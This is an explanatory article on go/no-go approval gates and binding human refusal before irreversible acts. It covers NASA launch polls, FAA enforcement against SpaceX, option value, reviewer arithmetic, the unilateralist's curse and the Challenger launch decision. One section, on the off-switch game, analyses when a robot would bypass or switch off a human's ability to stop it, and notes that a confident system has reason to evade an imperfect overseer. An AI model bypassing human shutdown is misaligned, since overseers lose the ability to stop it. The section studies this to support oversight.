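# Go/no-go approval and guaranteed human refusal before irreversible decisions about AI systems

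## What a go/no-go gate is and what makes a refusal guaranteed

A go/no-go gate is a point in a process that nobody may pass until a named person or body has decided to proceed. Space agencies place such gates before a launch, drug regulators before a medicine goes on sale, and armed forces before the use of certain weapons. Companies that build AI also use them before training or releasing a model, and before an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision) takes an action such as deleting a customer's files. A gate matters most when nobody could repair a mistake afterwards. Much then depends on whether the person deciding can refuse and have that refusal obeyed.

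### A launch poll and its parts

On 1 April 2026 NASA launched Artemis II, which took four astronauts around the Moon. About a quarter of an hour before liftoff, with the countdown clock stopped at ten minutes, the NASA test director called the positions one by one. In the broadcast transcript, CNN's *NASA Says Battery Issue Will Not Affect Today's Launch* (2026), ten of them answer "go", including the safety console, the flight director in Houston and the spacecraft's commander. The launch director, Charlie Blackwell-Thompson, then asked the chief engineers, the safety officers, the weather officer, the chair of the mission management team and finally the crew whether they knew of any constraint. All were go, and she told the test director, "You have a go to proceed with countdown."

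A gate of this kind has six parts: criteria, evidence, a decision authority, a default, a waiver route and a record.

The criteria are the conditions for a yes, and people set them in advance. In NASA's podcast episode *Artemis II* (2025), Blackwell-Thompson calls the launch commit criteria "your Go, No Go rules". Many are numerical limits. Under NASA's *Artemis II Weather Criteria*, the team may not launch through precipitation, or if the temperature at two set heights has stayed above 94.5 degrees Fahrenheit for 30 minutes. With a preset limit, the team does not have to argue during fuelling about how much leaking hydrogen is too much. NASA had set that limit at 16% after the first Artemis flight, and when the reading reached it during a fuelling rehearsal in February 2026, the team stopped the flow and reversed it, as Axios' *Fuel leak pushes NASA's Artemis II launch* (2026) reported.

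Evidence is whatever shows that the criteria hold. At 5 p.m. on launch day, engineers had a problem communicating with the flight termination system, which lets people on the ground destroy a rocket that veers off course. According to NASA's *Artemis II Launch Day Updates* (2026), the launch would be "no-go" without assurance that the system would work. Those who wanted to fly therefore had the burden of proof, and doubt about the system was enough to stop the launch even if nothing was broken. Engineers devised a test, ran it, and cleared the problem by 5:15. They also investigated a battery sensor that read too hot and concluded that the instrument was probably at fault. That conclusion is also evidence, though weaker than a passed test.

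The decision authority is the person or body whose approval the gate requires, here the launch director. The default is what happens if nobody decides. NASA's published countdown includes planned holds, during which the team stops the clock. A 30-minute hold begins 40 minutes before liftoff, and the launch director polls the team during it. The last ten minutes of the countdown begin only after she gives her go, so the default is that the rocket does not launch.

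A waiver is formal permission to proceed despite an unmet criterion. Most serious gates need a way to grant waivers because the people who write the rules cannot foresee every case, but if anyone can get one just by asking, the criteria have no force. The record shows who answered what, when and on which evidence. The people at the Artemis positions answered aloud on a shared voice channel, and NASA entered the unanimous "go" in its public log at 6:22 p.m., thirteen minutes before liftoff.

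### Adviser, approver, veto holder, stopper

Four roles around a gate are easy to run together, partly because one person may hold several of them.

An adviser gives an opinion that the decision authority may reject. If NASA's Artemis weather team sees a hazard that the written criteria do not cover, it reports the hazard to the launch director, who decides whether it rules out a launch. The engineers who argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 were also advisers, as were the members of the External Advisory Group that Ofqual, the UK exams regulator, set up around its grading algorithm in 2020. The group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, which gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a review by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes the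 Ofqual case.

An approver is someone whose yes the process requires, but approvers often don't have a veto. If a manager can get someone more senior to overrule an approver's refusal, the refusal only delays the action. A veto holder's refusal is final. A veto holder doesn't need the power to order the action. For example, an agency that licenses rocket launches can forbid a flight, but it can't make a company fly.

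The stopper can halt something that is already running. Cady Coleman, a retired astronaut, described one to CNN during the Artemis coverage. On one of her launches, a console operator stopped the countdown about eight seconds before liftoff because of a hydrogen leak. The rule at the time required two readings before an abort. He had one, and he knew the engines would light if he waited for another. NASA later changed the rule to match what he did. This is one person's recollection on live television, but it illustrates the stopper's difficulty, because the rule required more evidence for a stop than he had time to collect.

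In the study of automation, a system with a human in the loop acts only if a person approves, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless a person intervenes. The Artemis countdown changes from the first to the second with ten minutes left on the clock. Until then, it needs the launch director's go. Afterwards, an automatic sequencer runs the count, and people watch their data for a reason to stop it. NASA's rules allow a pause of up to three minutes between six minutes and one and a half minutes before liftoff, but once a second automatic sequencer takes over, about half a minute before liftoff, any stop ends the attempt for the day.

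When a human is on the loop, silence counts as approval. That is tolerable in a countdown, where a roomful of trained people has just finished checking everything and watches for ten minutes. It is much less tolerable when one person watches for hours. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver, as EDPS recounts, was watching a television show on her phone. Her inattention had the same effect as consent. A human in the loop can also fail by approving out of habit, which is called rubber-stamping. EDPS treats a decision as effectively automated if a person accepts it mainly because a machine produced it.

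### Irreversibility as a matter of degree

A decision is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects at acceptable cost in the time available. Because cost and time vary, irreversibility is a matter of degree. The Artemis gates come before steps that differ in how easily they can be reversed. The launch team makes a separate go/no-go decision before fuelling, which it can reverse by draining the tanks. Another poll takes place before liftoff, which nobody can reverse. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 2* (2026) reports a further poll a day later, before an engine burn of five minutes and 49 seconds that would send the crew out of Earth orbit toward the Moon.

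Decisions about AI systems spread out along the same scale.

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, is nearly irreversible. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Once people have downloaded them, the developer can take down the original but cannot recall the copies, and anyone with a copy can retrain it to remove the developer's safeguards.

How reversible it is to delete a production database, the live data behind a running service, depends on its backups. If there is a recent backup, stored where the same command could not reach it, the organisation loses some hours of work and whatever users entered since the last copy. If no backup survives, the data are gone. An organisation can often make a decision more reversible by preparing for it, and sometimes that takes less work than guarding the decision with a gate.

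Offering a model through an interface is the most reversible of the three, because the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and can cut off access the same day. But if a user has already broken into a hospital's network through a security flaw found with the model's help, cutting off access does not undo the break-in. Control over access may therefore not be reason enough to grant it widely. In 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not broadly release its model Claude Mythos Preview. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* (2026) discusses that decision in the context of the dangers the latest models pose to infrastructure, privacy and security.

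In a checklist on human intervention, EDPS (2026) asks for "more formalised, robust, and fail-safe oversight processes" where the risk to people's rights is high, and accepts lighter ones where it is low. The conditions that follow are for high-risk decisions.

### Five conditions for a guaranteed refusal

A binding refusal stops the action whatever others want. A guaranteed refusal is a binding one that will also hold under pressure, and the five conditions below test whether it will. The conditions were written for this reference and are not a published standard.

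1. Default. Silence means no: if nobody decides, the action does not happen.
2. Independence. Those who want to proceed cannot remove or overrule the person who refuses.
3. Information. The relevant evidence reaches that person, including the evidence against going ahead.
4. Time. That person has time to decide before the act.
5. Enforcement. A refusal actually prevents the act.

The closest published list to these five conditions is one that EDPS takes from Sterz and colleagues. It defines oversight as effective when the operator has a means to intervene, access to relevant information, agency (the standing to override the system) and "fitting intentions". EDPS separately asks organisations to allow enough time for review. Four of the five conditions therefore have counterparts in EDPS. The default does not, probably because EDPS concentrates on people who supervise systems already in operation,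 where the action goes ahead unless someone steps in.

A real limit of the five conditions is that they leave out intentions. Between 2016 and 2019, an Australian scheme known as Robodebt matched tax records against welfare claims and issued debt notices. According to the EDPS, staff had the power to override the notices and understood enough to do so, but management set targets for volume, and many employees passed the notices without proper review. A gate can meet all five conditions and still have someone at it who never refuses. The conditions secure the power to refuse, but whether people use it has to be tested by experiment.

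The default is the easiest condition to write down, but it is also easy to weaken. In May 2023, SpaceX asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses US commercial launches, for permission to drop a readiness poll held two hours before liftoff. The FAA alleges that SpaceX launched on 18 June without holding the poll, although the agency had not approved the change, and it proposed a civil penalty of $175,000 for the missing poll. Under a rule that treats no answer as a refusal, a gate stays in place while a request to remove it is pending, until someone with authority removes it.

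Reviewers can lose their independence even when they keep the formal authority to refuse. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, and client advisers had formal authority to override it. EDPS found that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The advisers also lacked time, because they had too much work, and information, because they saw the results in a form that was hard to assess.

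The contested condition for AI developers is independence. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) object that companies such as Google define their own danger thresholds and decide for themselves whether a model has crossed them. They point out that food and drug makers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their own products' safety. Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview is some evidence on the other side, since a developer did refuse. But a company can reverse its own refusal, and under commercial pressure it may want to. The harder objection to giving an outsider the power to refuse is that the people who understand a new model best mostly work for the company that built it. An outsider may therefore be more independent but less informed, unless someone obliges the company to hand over its evidence.

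A gate can look sound in every other respect and still lack enforcement. FAA rules limit the expected number of public casualties from a launch to 0.0001, or one per 10,000 launches. Before a test flight of its Starship prototype SN8 in December 2020, SpaceX asked for a waiver to exceed this limit. SpaceNews reported that the concern was the distant effect of a blast wave. The FAA refused the waiver, but SpaceX launched anyway on 9 December. The vehicle exploded on landing and hurt nobody.

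By the FAA's account, the first four conditions held. The licence did not permit the flight without a waiver, and SpaceX could neither dismiss nor overrule the agency. The agency had received and rejected SpaceX's weather and modelling data, and its on-site inspector warned of non-compliance throughout the launch process. The conditions on information and time are open to some dispute. Fox Business' *SpaceX ignored multiple FAA warnings about December Starship launch*, drawing on documents obtained by The Verge, reported that SpaceX believed the inspector lacked the latest information, and that the rejection came only a day after a first launch attempt had failed. Even if SpaceX was right about the inspector, it should have supplied the information and waited for an answer.

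The FAA had no control over the launch itself. The Artemis countdown restarts when the launch director says so, but at SpaceX's Texas site the FAA had only an inspector, while the company controlled the launch. The FAA's powers took effect afterwards, when it suspended testing for seven weeks and required an investigation. It then said that it expected to take no further enforcement action. Jared Zambrano-Stout, a former official in the FAA's launch-licensing office, told SpaceNews that SpaceX had taken "a calculated risk with your life and property". A suspension may make a company more careful about its next flight, but it could not have helped anyone if the blast from this one had reached them.

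## Why irreversible decisions call for a human refusal, and when a gate does harm

The FAA could act against SpaceX only after the rocket had flown. The argument for a refusal that takes effect before an irreversible act assumes that some errors can't be repaired, that evidence about an act usually improves with time, and that refusing, unlike going ahead, leaves the choice open. If all three assumptions hold, a launch or release should have to look more than slightly better than waiting. But each assumption can be false, and a gate with a bad enough reviewer does more harm than no gate.

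### The value of keeping a choice open

The reasoning comes from the economics of conservation. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a separate article by Claude Henry from the same year studied planners deciding whether to develop a natural area. A planner who compares only the expected benefits of developing with those of preserving will develop too readily, because the comparison leaves out what the planner could learn by waiting.

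OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the point with a forest that a planner can either keep or permanently clear for farming. The value of the crops is known, but the value of the forest depends on whether it holds useful genetic information, which the planner will learn by waiting one period. Keeping the forest is worth 320 in total if it does and 60 if it does not, while clearing it late is worth 140 in either case. If the two outcomes are equally likely, a commitment to keep the forest forever is worth 190 on average. Waiting is worth 230, because the planner can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if not. Clearing the forest today is therefore justified only if doing so is worth more than 230, whereas the threshold in a conventional comparison would be 190.

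Option value, or quasi-option value, is the economists' term for the gain from choosing later. Fisher (1997) returned to the model after two decades in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* and wrote this gain as E[max] − max E. The first term is the average result if the planner learns the facts before picking the best option, and the second is the best average result if the planner has to pick beforehand. The difference is never negative, because a planner who learns something can always ignore it and follow the original plan. It doesn't depend on any dislike of risk, but Fisher states that it does require that waiting bring information and that the planner still be free to act on it.

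The first condition often fails. The OECD accepts that delay gains nothing if no further information can resolve the ignorance. A reviewer may therefore gain nothing by postponing a release without ordering a test or naming the result that would change the answer. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* describes a harder case, in which only an irreversible commitment, such as releasing genetically modified organisms, brings new information. The case for waiting can then disappear. AI developers could similarly argue that nobody finds out how a model fails until the public uses it. That is a reasonable argument for offering the model through an interface, which the developer can still shut off, but a weak one for publishing its weights.

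Refusals can also be irreversible. The legal scholar Sunstein (2010) observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time passes, and he finds the idea of irreversibility poorly defined. The OECD describes this problem in climate policy. Waiting for better science avoids sinking money into controls that may prove unnecessary, but the planet may warm irreversibly in the meantime. In medicine, a patient can die while a regulator waits for another trial. A refusal is therefore not automatically the cautious choice, and it is more useful to compare how hard a mistaken approval and a mistaken refusal would each be to reverse.

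Option value can exist and still be small. The OECD found only a handful of attempts to measure it. In one, Bulte and colleagues (2002) concluded that uncertainty justified conserving more tropical forest in Costa Rica, but that uncertainty mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. The value of a gate likewise depends mainly on the size of the possible loss and how well the reviewer can spot it.

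### The off-switch game

Option value is only a reason to wait. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a reason to have a person decide. In its model, a robot is built to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the human, U, may be positive or negative. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, which gives U. It can switch itself off, which gives 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed, which gives U, or switch the robot off, which gives 0.

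Suppose the human knows U and refuses only harmful actions. If the robot waits for the human's decision, the result is U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, so the expected result is E[max(U,0)]. Without the human, the robot's best policy is to act if the action looks good on average and otherwise switch itself off, which gives max(E[U],0). The expected result of waiting is never lower than this, which is Fisher's inequality again, with the human's decision in place of the information that the planner gains by waiting.

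If a release has a 97% chance of gaining 10 and a 3% chance of losing 200, its expected value is 9.7 − 6 = 3.7, so a developer going by averages would proceed. A reviewer who always knew which outcome would follow, and could refuse the losing releases, would raise the expected value to 9.7 by removing the expected loss of 6.

The human in the game is useful because she knows something about U that the robot does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast her with lightning, which can also stop the robot but strikes regardless of whether the action is harmful. Waiting for such a random stop is never better than choosing the better of acting and switching off. A human reviewer who has no better evidence than the developer, or who approves everything out of habit, is no more useful than a random stop.

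The guarantee also no longer holds if the human makes mistakes. A refusal can stop a good action, and an approval can let through a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme case of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so an off switch within the toddler's reach makes the journey more dangerous.

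They also give a formula for the cases in between. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ², waiting adds

σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human allows an action of a given value, π′ is the rate at which that probability rises with the value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is very uncertain and the human's answers follow the true value closely. The second term is the value that would be lost if the overrulings came at random. Deferring to the human is beneficial only when the first term is larger.

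This calculation assumes a normal distribution, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model of human error assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic. It extends the analysis to any pattern of belief and error, and finds that five statistics are enough to determine what the robot does. The assumption about error is particularly optimistic for irreversible decisions, because reviewers rarely see a catastrophe and so have little practice in recognising one.

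The robot's confidence also matters, because a robot that is certain of U has no reason to defer to anybody who might be wrong. A developer that is certain its model is safe has the same reason to bypass an imperfect reviewer, even if it is sincere. The gate therefore needs enforcement, because the developer most likely to be wrong about a danger may also see the least point in the review.

### What an imperfect reviewer adds

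We can use the release example to measure the damage done by the reviewer's mistakes. Suppose the reviewer stops a share d of bad releases and a share f of good ones. Stopping the bad releases saves 6d and stopping the good ones gives up 9.7f, so the gate changes the ungated value of 3.7 by 6d − 9.7f.

A careful reviewer with d = 0.8 and f = 0.1 raises the total to 7.53. A poor one with d = 0.3 and f = 0.5 lowers it to 0.65, even though this reviewer prevents 30% of the catastrophes. Because 97% of releases are good, stopping half of them loses more value than preventing those catastrophes saves. A reviewer is worth having only if they are at least 1.62 times as likely to stop a bad release as a good one. A reviewer who decided by coin toss would halve the value of the release, to 1.85. Only experiments can show where real reviewers fall between these cases.

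Suppose instead that a mistake is recoverable, so that a bad release loses 5 rather than 200. The ungated release is then worth 9.55, and even a perfect reviewer could add only 0.15. The careful reviewer, with the same skill as before, reduces the value to 8.70. With d still at 0.8, the gate would help only if the reviewer mistakenly stopped fewer than about 1.2% of good releases. When the possible loss was 200, the reviewer could stop up to 49% of them before the gate did harm. Gates therefore belong at irreversible steps, and when a step is easy to undo, it is usually better to go ahead and reverse any mistakes afterwards.

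A very large loss creates the opposite problem. If a bad release loses 2,000, releasing without a gate is worth −50.3 on average, so without a reviewer it is best never to release. Even the careful reviewer lets through a fifth of the bad releases, so the average result with that reviewer is −3.27, which is much better than releasing everything but worse than releasing nothing. If the worst outcome is bad enough, one good reviewer is not enough protection, and the choice is between a better gate and a ban.

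The arithmetic so far has treated refusals as final, which overstates the harm done by most mistaken ones. Suppose a good release refused today goes out later, once the developer has better evidence, and the delay loses 1 of the 10 it would have gained. If the bad releases stay refused, the gate with the poor reviewer adds 1.8 − 0.485, or about 1.3, instead of taking away 3.05. Letting developers reapply quickly and easily can therefore improve a gate more than a more accurate reviewer would. The original arithmetic still applies when a good action has only one chance, as when a patient will not survive until the next review.

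Review takes time, even for releases that pass. The careful reviewer adds 3.83 per release when the possible loss is 200, so that gate is worth having only if the delay loses less than that. In medicine, the harm from delay includes the deaths of people whom an earlier approval would have saved, and these must be counted alongside the deaths a bad drug would have caused.

Developers also argue that refusing achieves little if a rival will go first, but a gate can still benefit the public. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a rival releases an equivalent model anyway, with the same consequences. The careful reviewer then prevents only a fifth of the harm, worth 0.96, while the developer still loses 0.97 from mistaken refusals. A developer that counts all the harm but only its own gains would find the gate worthless. But the rival's model would also bring the same benefits, so the public loses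 only a fifth as much from a mistaken refusal, and the gate still adds 0.77. The developers' argument is stronger if the rival's model would be more dangerous than the one refused, but a developer has an interest in believing that and ought to show evidence for it.

### Several reviewers

An organisation worried about approving a bad release may give several people a veto. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compared two ways of arranging reviewers who make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a project must pass every reviewer in turn. In a polyarchy, any one reviewer can approve it, just as an inventor rejected by one firm can try another. If each of two reviewers accepts a project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p). The polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

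The arrangements differ only over projects on which the reviewers disagree. Giving each reviewer a veto is right only if those projects lose money on average. A committee, which approves a project when a set number of members vote for it, falls between the two arrangements. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out how large such a committee should be and how many votes it should require.

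The table applies these arrangements to the release example. Every reviewer has d = 0.8 and f = 0.1 and makes mistakes independently of the others. The last two columns give the expected value of a release when a bad release loses 200 and when it loses 2,000.

| Gate | Bad releases that pass | Good releases stopped | Value, loss of 200 | Value, loss of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 3.70 | −50.30 |
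| One reviewer | 20% | 10% | 7.53 | −3.27 |
| Two, each with a veto | 4% | 19% | 7.62 | 5.46 |
| Three, each with a veto | 0.8% | 27.1% | 7.02 | 6.59 |
| Three, majority decides | 10.4% | 2.8% | 8.80 | 3.19 |
| Three, any one yes suffices | 48.8% | 0.1% | 6.76 | −19.59 |

Three reviewers with a veto each let through fewer than one bad release in a hundred, but they also block more than a quarter of the good ones. With a possible loss of 200, this arrangement is slightly worse than a single reviewer, and a majority vote is better than both. With a possible loss of 2,000, three vetoes are the best arrangement in the table. An organisation that uses the same approval chain for everything will therefore have too many vetoes over its ordinary decisions, too few over its most serious ones, or both.

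These figures depend heavily on how independent the reviewers' mistakes are. If all three make identical mistakes, they refuse the same releases, and three vetoes are no better than one. Real reviewers share some mistakes but not all. Three officials who read the same summary from the developer will tend to miss whatever it leaves out, however independent they are of one another. To gain much from a third veto, an organisation would have to give the third reviewer a different source of evidence, such as a separate test of the model.

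Reviewers may also change their behaviour when they know that others will check their work. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, an organisation does best when reviewers in a hierarchy apply a lower standard than those in a polyarchy, because another reviewer will check whatever they pass. This becomes dangerous if somebody later removes the second reviewer and the first keeps applying the lower standard.

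Sah and Stiglitz also compare a rule that everyone must approve with a rule that anyone may veto. The two rules produce the same decisions as long as every reviewer answers and every answer arrives, but they require different communication. Under the veto rule, a reviewer has to tell the others about every refusal, and the project proceeds if that message is never sent or gets lost. Under the approval rule, a missing message stops the project, which makes this rule safer for an irreversible step.

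### The unilateralist's curse

A gate inside one company does not bind any other. If five companies hold the weights of equally dangerous models, the public gets such weights as soon as any one of them decides to publish. This works like the arrangement in the last row of the table, although nobody chose it.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses this situation. Each of N agents estimates the value of an action and takes it if the estimate is positive. All of them want the best for everyone, and their estimates are right on average, but each contains a random error. The agent with the highest estimate decides the outcome, and the highest of several estimates is likely to be too high. Bidders at an auction face the same problem, because the winner is often the one who most overvalued the goods.

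In the main example from Bostrom and colleagues, the action is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors in the agents' estimates of that value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent would take the action about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent takes it rises to about 50% with four agents and 58% with five. This can happen even if no agent is selfish or reckless. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, and he thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they multiplied into one of the country's most reviled pests. The problem is worse when, as with that release, nobody can reverse the action.

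An agent can correct for the curse by considering what it means that nobody else has acted. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, where good and bad actions are initially equally common, two agents should each act only if their estimate of the action's value exceeds 0.54, and four only if it exceeds 1. A developer about to publish something that its competitors have held back would likewise need to think that publishing is much more than mildly beneficial. This correction assumes that the others considered acting and declined, which a developer may not be able to find out.

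A simpler remedy is to let one agent decide for all. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) tried the deliberately silly rule that the tallest person decides and everyone else complies. It did nearly as well as the full calculation. The rule works because only one person's mistakes can start the action, but it offers no protection if that person has poor judgement. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas therefore recommend deferring to laws or established institutions that prevent unilateral action. One example is an agreement among scientific journals to screen papers for information especially open to misuse, made after two studies had appeared that some people thought would help in developing biological weapons.

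The evidence that people should generally defer in this way is thin. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critique, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede the historical record does not support their principle. Groups can be wrong too, and some people who acted without permission were right. This objection is strongest when others can correct the person who acts alone, and much weaker when a single mistaken release is permanent, but even then it is a reason to let a dissenter apply again with new evidence.

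### Vetoes that serve other ends

The curse also applies when each agent can block an action. If five agents each have a veto and the action's true value is +1, the chance that at least one mistakenly blocks it is the same 58%. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto any resolution that is not procedural. In the Council's early years, the Soviet Union often used its veto to keep new members out of the United Nations.

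Some vetoes of this kind may be honest errors, but others reflect national interest. A gate for AI could be misused in similar ways. A reviewer with links to a competitor could delay a release for the competitor's benefit, and a government could withhold approval until a company changed what its model told users about politics. Such refusals stop good releases without catching any more bad ones. A developer could also capture the gate by appointing a veto holder who will never refuse, and then cite the gate as proof of its caution.

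If a developer considers a refusal improper, a body with no stake in the release could hear the complaint while the refusal stays in force. The developer cannot be allowed to overrule the refusal itself, because then the refusal would no longer be independent. The rules could also require the veto holder to name the criterion that the release failed and the evidence that would satisfy it, which would make an ulterior motive harder to hide. A narrow veto also helps, because somebody who can block only the publication of a model's weights has much less to bargain with than somebody who can block everything the company does.

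## The decision to launch Challenger and NASA's later gates

On the evening of 27 January 1986, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets refused to recommend launching in the cold, but its managers withdrew the refusal before midnight. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 the next morning. A joint in its right booster failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the accident, chaired by William Rogers, found that NASA had followed its approval procedure step by step, and that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the refusal.

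### The chain of approval in 1986

Launch approval passed through four levels, starting with the contractors at Level IV. Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that built the boosters, certified them in writing to Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Mulloy and the other project managers, at Level III, then certified their parts of the vehicle to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, at Level II. About two weeks before a launch, Jesse Moore, NASA's associate administrator for space flight, chaired the Level I Flight Readiness Review for the whole shuttle. Challenger passed this review on 15 January.

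A Mission Management Team took over for the last 48 hours before launch. It met a day before launch to settle open items, and senior officials encouraged everyone to report new problems after that. NASA had launch commit criteria, limits like those it later used for Artemis II. One was a minimum air temperature of 31°F, as Mulloy told the Presidential Commission, but none covered the temperature of the booster joints. On the final morning, Aldrich polled NASA's engineering managers and the maker of the orbiter, the winged vehicle that carried the crew, before deciding to proceed.

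Each level relied on the one below it for facts. Joseph Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for booster programmes, signed the boosters' certification on 9 January without mentioning a known problem with their seals. Nobody else mentioned it in the readiness papers, which were several inches thick.

### The seals and the waived constraint

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. At each joint between segments, called a field joint, two rubber O-rings kept the hot gas in, with the second as a backup for the first. A test in 1977 showed that pressure bent the joint open, not closed as Thiokol's engineers had expected. An open joint could leave the second ring out of contact with the metal it had to seal against. Marshall's engineers objected to the design in several memos, and in 1982 Marshall's management accepted that the backup might not work. NASA's rules required a waiver to fly a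 joint without a dependable backup, and headquarters granted one in March 1983, less than a week before the next flight.

The Presidential Commission traced how much damage to the rings NASA and Thiokol were prepared to accept. The designers had expected no hot gas to reach the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, inspectors found a ring that had lost 0.053 inches to erosion. By 1984 Thiokol had calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most, and it pointed to a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed, a margin of about 5%. In April 1985, the first ring in a booster's nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. The second ring held, but the gas eroded it too.

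Mulloy responded in July 1985 with a launch constraint. By NASA's definition, a constraint stood until engineers had fixed the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not recur on the next flight. But Mulloy could also waive it, and did so for six flights in a row before Challenger's. By his testimony, he could meet a constraint by presenting the latest damage at the readiness review and showing that it was within past experience.

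The constraint also covered only the nozzle joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut and commissioner, asked Mulloy why he had not put one on the field joint, the kind that failed on Challenger, since the damage had discredited a calculation method that NASA used for both. He replied that erosion of a second ring was new, and that the higher-pressure leak check already used on the field joints guaranteed that the first ring could seal.

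That leak check had probably been making the damage worse. Engineers pumped air into the joint to see whether the rings held, and at 200 pounds per square inch the air blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. Only one field joint had shown damage in the first nine flights, but after NASA raised the test pressure, more than half of the missions had field joint damage. Mulloy and Thiokol's Brian Russell both testified that they had known about the connection between the test pressure and the damage.

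In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the seal problems on Marshall's tracking list, although nobody had fixed them. When Rogers asked why, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said that he had rejected the request, but the staff who kept the list recorded the problem as closed on 23 January. Mulloy blamed their error for the launch constraint's absence from Challenger's readiness review. The error can explain only part of that absence, because the entry came eight days after Moore's review, and the commissioners found no mention of the constraint in the briefings for earlier flights either.

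NASA's rules required Mulloy's office to report the constraint to Level II. The Presidential Commission found that the office had told neither Level II nor Level I. Mulloy could therefore waive the constraint without anyone above Marshall knowing it existed.

### The teleconference of 27 January

High winds had postponed the launch that day, and forecasters expected about 26°F at the next attempt. Around 2:30 p.m. Eastern time, Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, gathered engineers in Utah to discuss the cold. On the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, the O-rings had been at 53°F. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, asked for a teleconference with NASA and told his colleagues in Utah that this should be an engineering decision.

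On a first call at 5:45 p.m., Judson Lovingood of Marshall understood Thiokol to be asking for a delay. He advised his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Aldrich. Reinartz thought Thiokol was only raising questions and decided not to alert him.

The main call began at 8:45 p.m., with 34 people at three sites. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialised in the seals, explained that a cold ring is harder and moves into the gap more slowly. He later compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. The delay mattered because the joint began to bend open as soon as the motor ignited. Thiokol expected the second ring to work as a backup during the first 0.17 seconds but thought this unlikely after 0.33 seconds. If the first ring sealed late, the second might no longer work as a backup.

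Boisjoly's main evidence was the January 1985 flight. Soot had passed the first ring in two field joints and blackened the grease behind it, along arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. Later that year, Thiokol had also run bench tests that pulled metal plates away from a ring about as fast as the joint would open. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

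A flight in October 1985 was a counterexample, because it had let soot past its O-rings at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had let through more soot, and blacker soot, but when someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then gave the company's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F. That was the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown, and nobody had calculated that the seals would fail below it.

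The flight records contained better evidence. The managers compared only the flights with damaged rings, which had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, and saw no pattern. The Presidential Commission later added the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage in the field joints, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage was about one in 300. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the commissioners drew the line between cold and warm after seeing the results, but even a rough version of it would have helped Boisjoly.

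Mulloy asked Kilminster for his position, and Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch. Mulloy replied that Thiokol's data did not change NASA's reasons for accepting a joint with one working ring in 1982. He objected to setting a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and said NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objections.

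At about 10:30 p.m. Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and the Thiokol group in Utah talked privately for half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, an engineer, sketched the joint again on a notepad, and Boisjoly showed his photographs of the soot. Both gave up when they saw nobody was listening. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching. Mason then asked Lund "to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat", and four managers, including Lund and Kilminster, made the decision among themselves.

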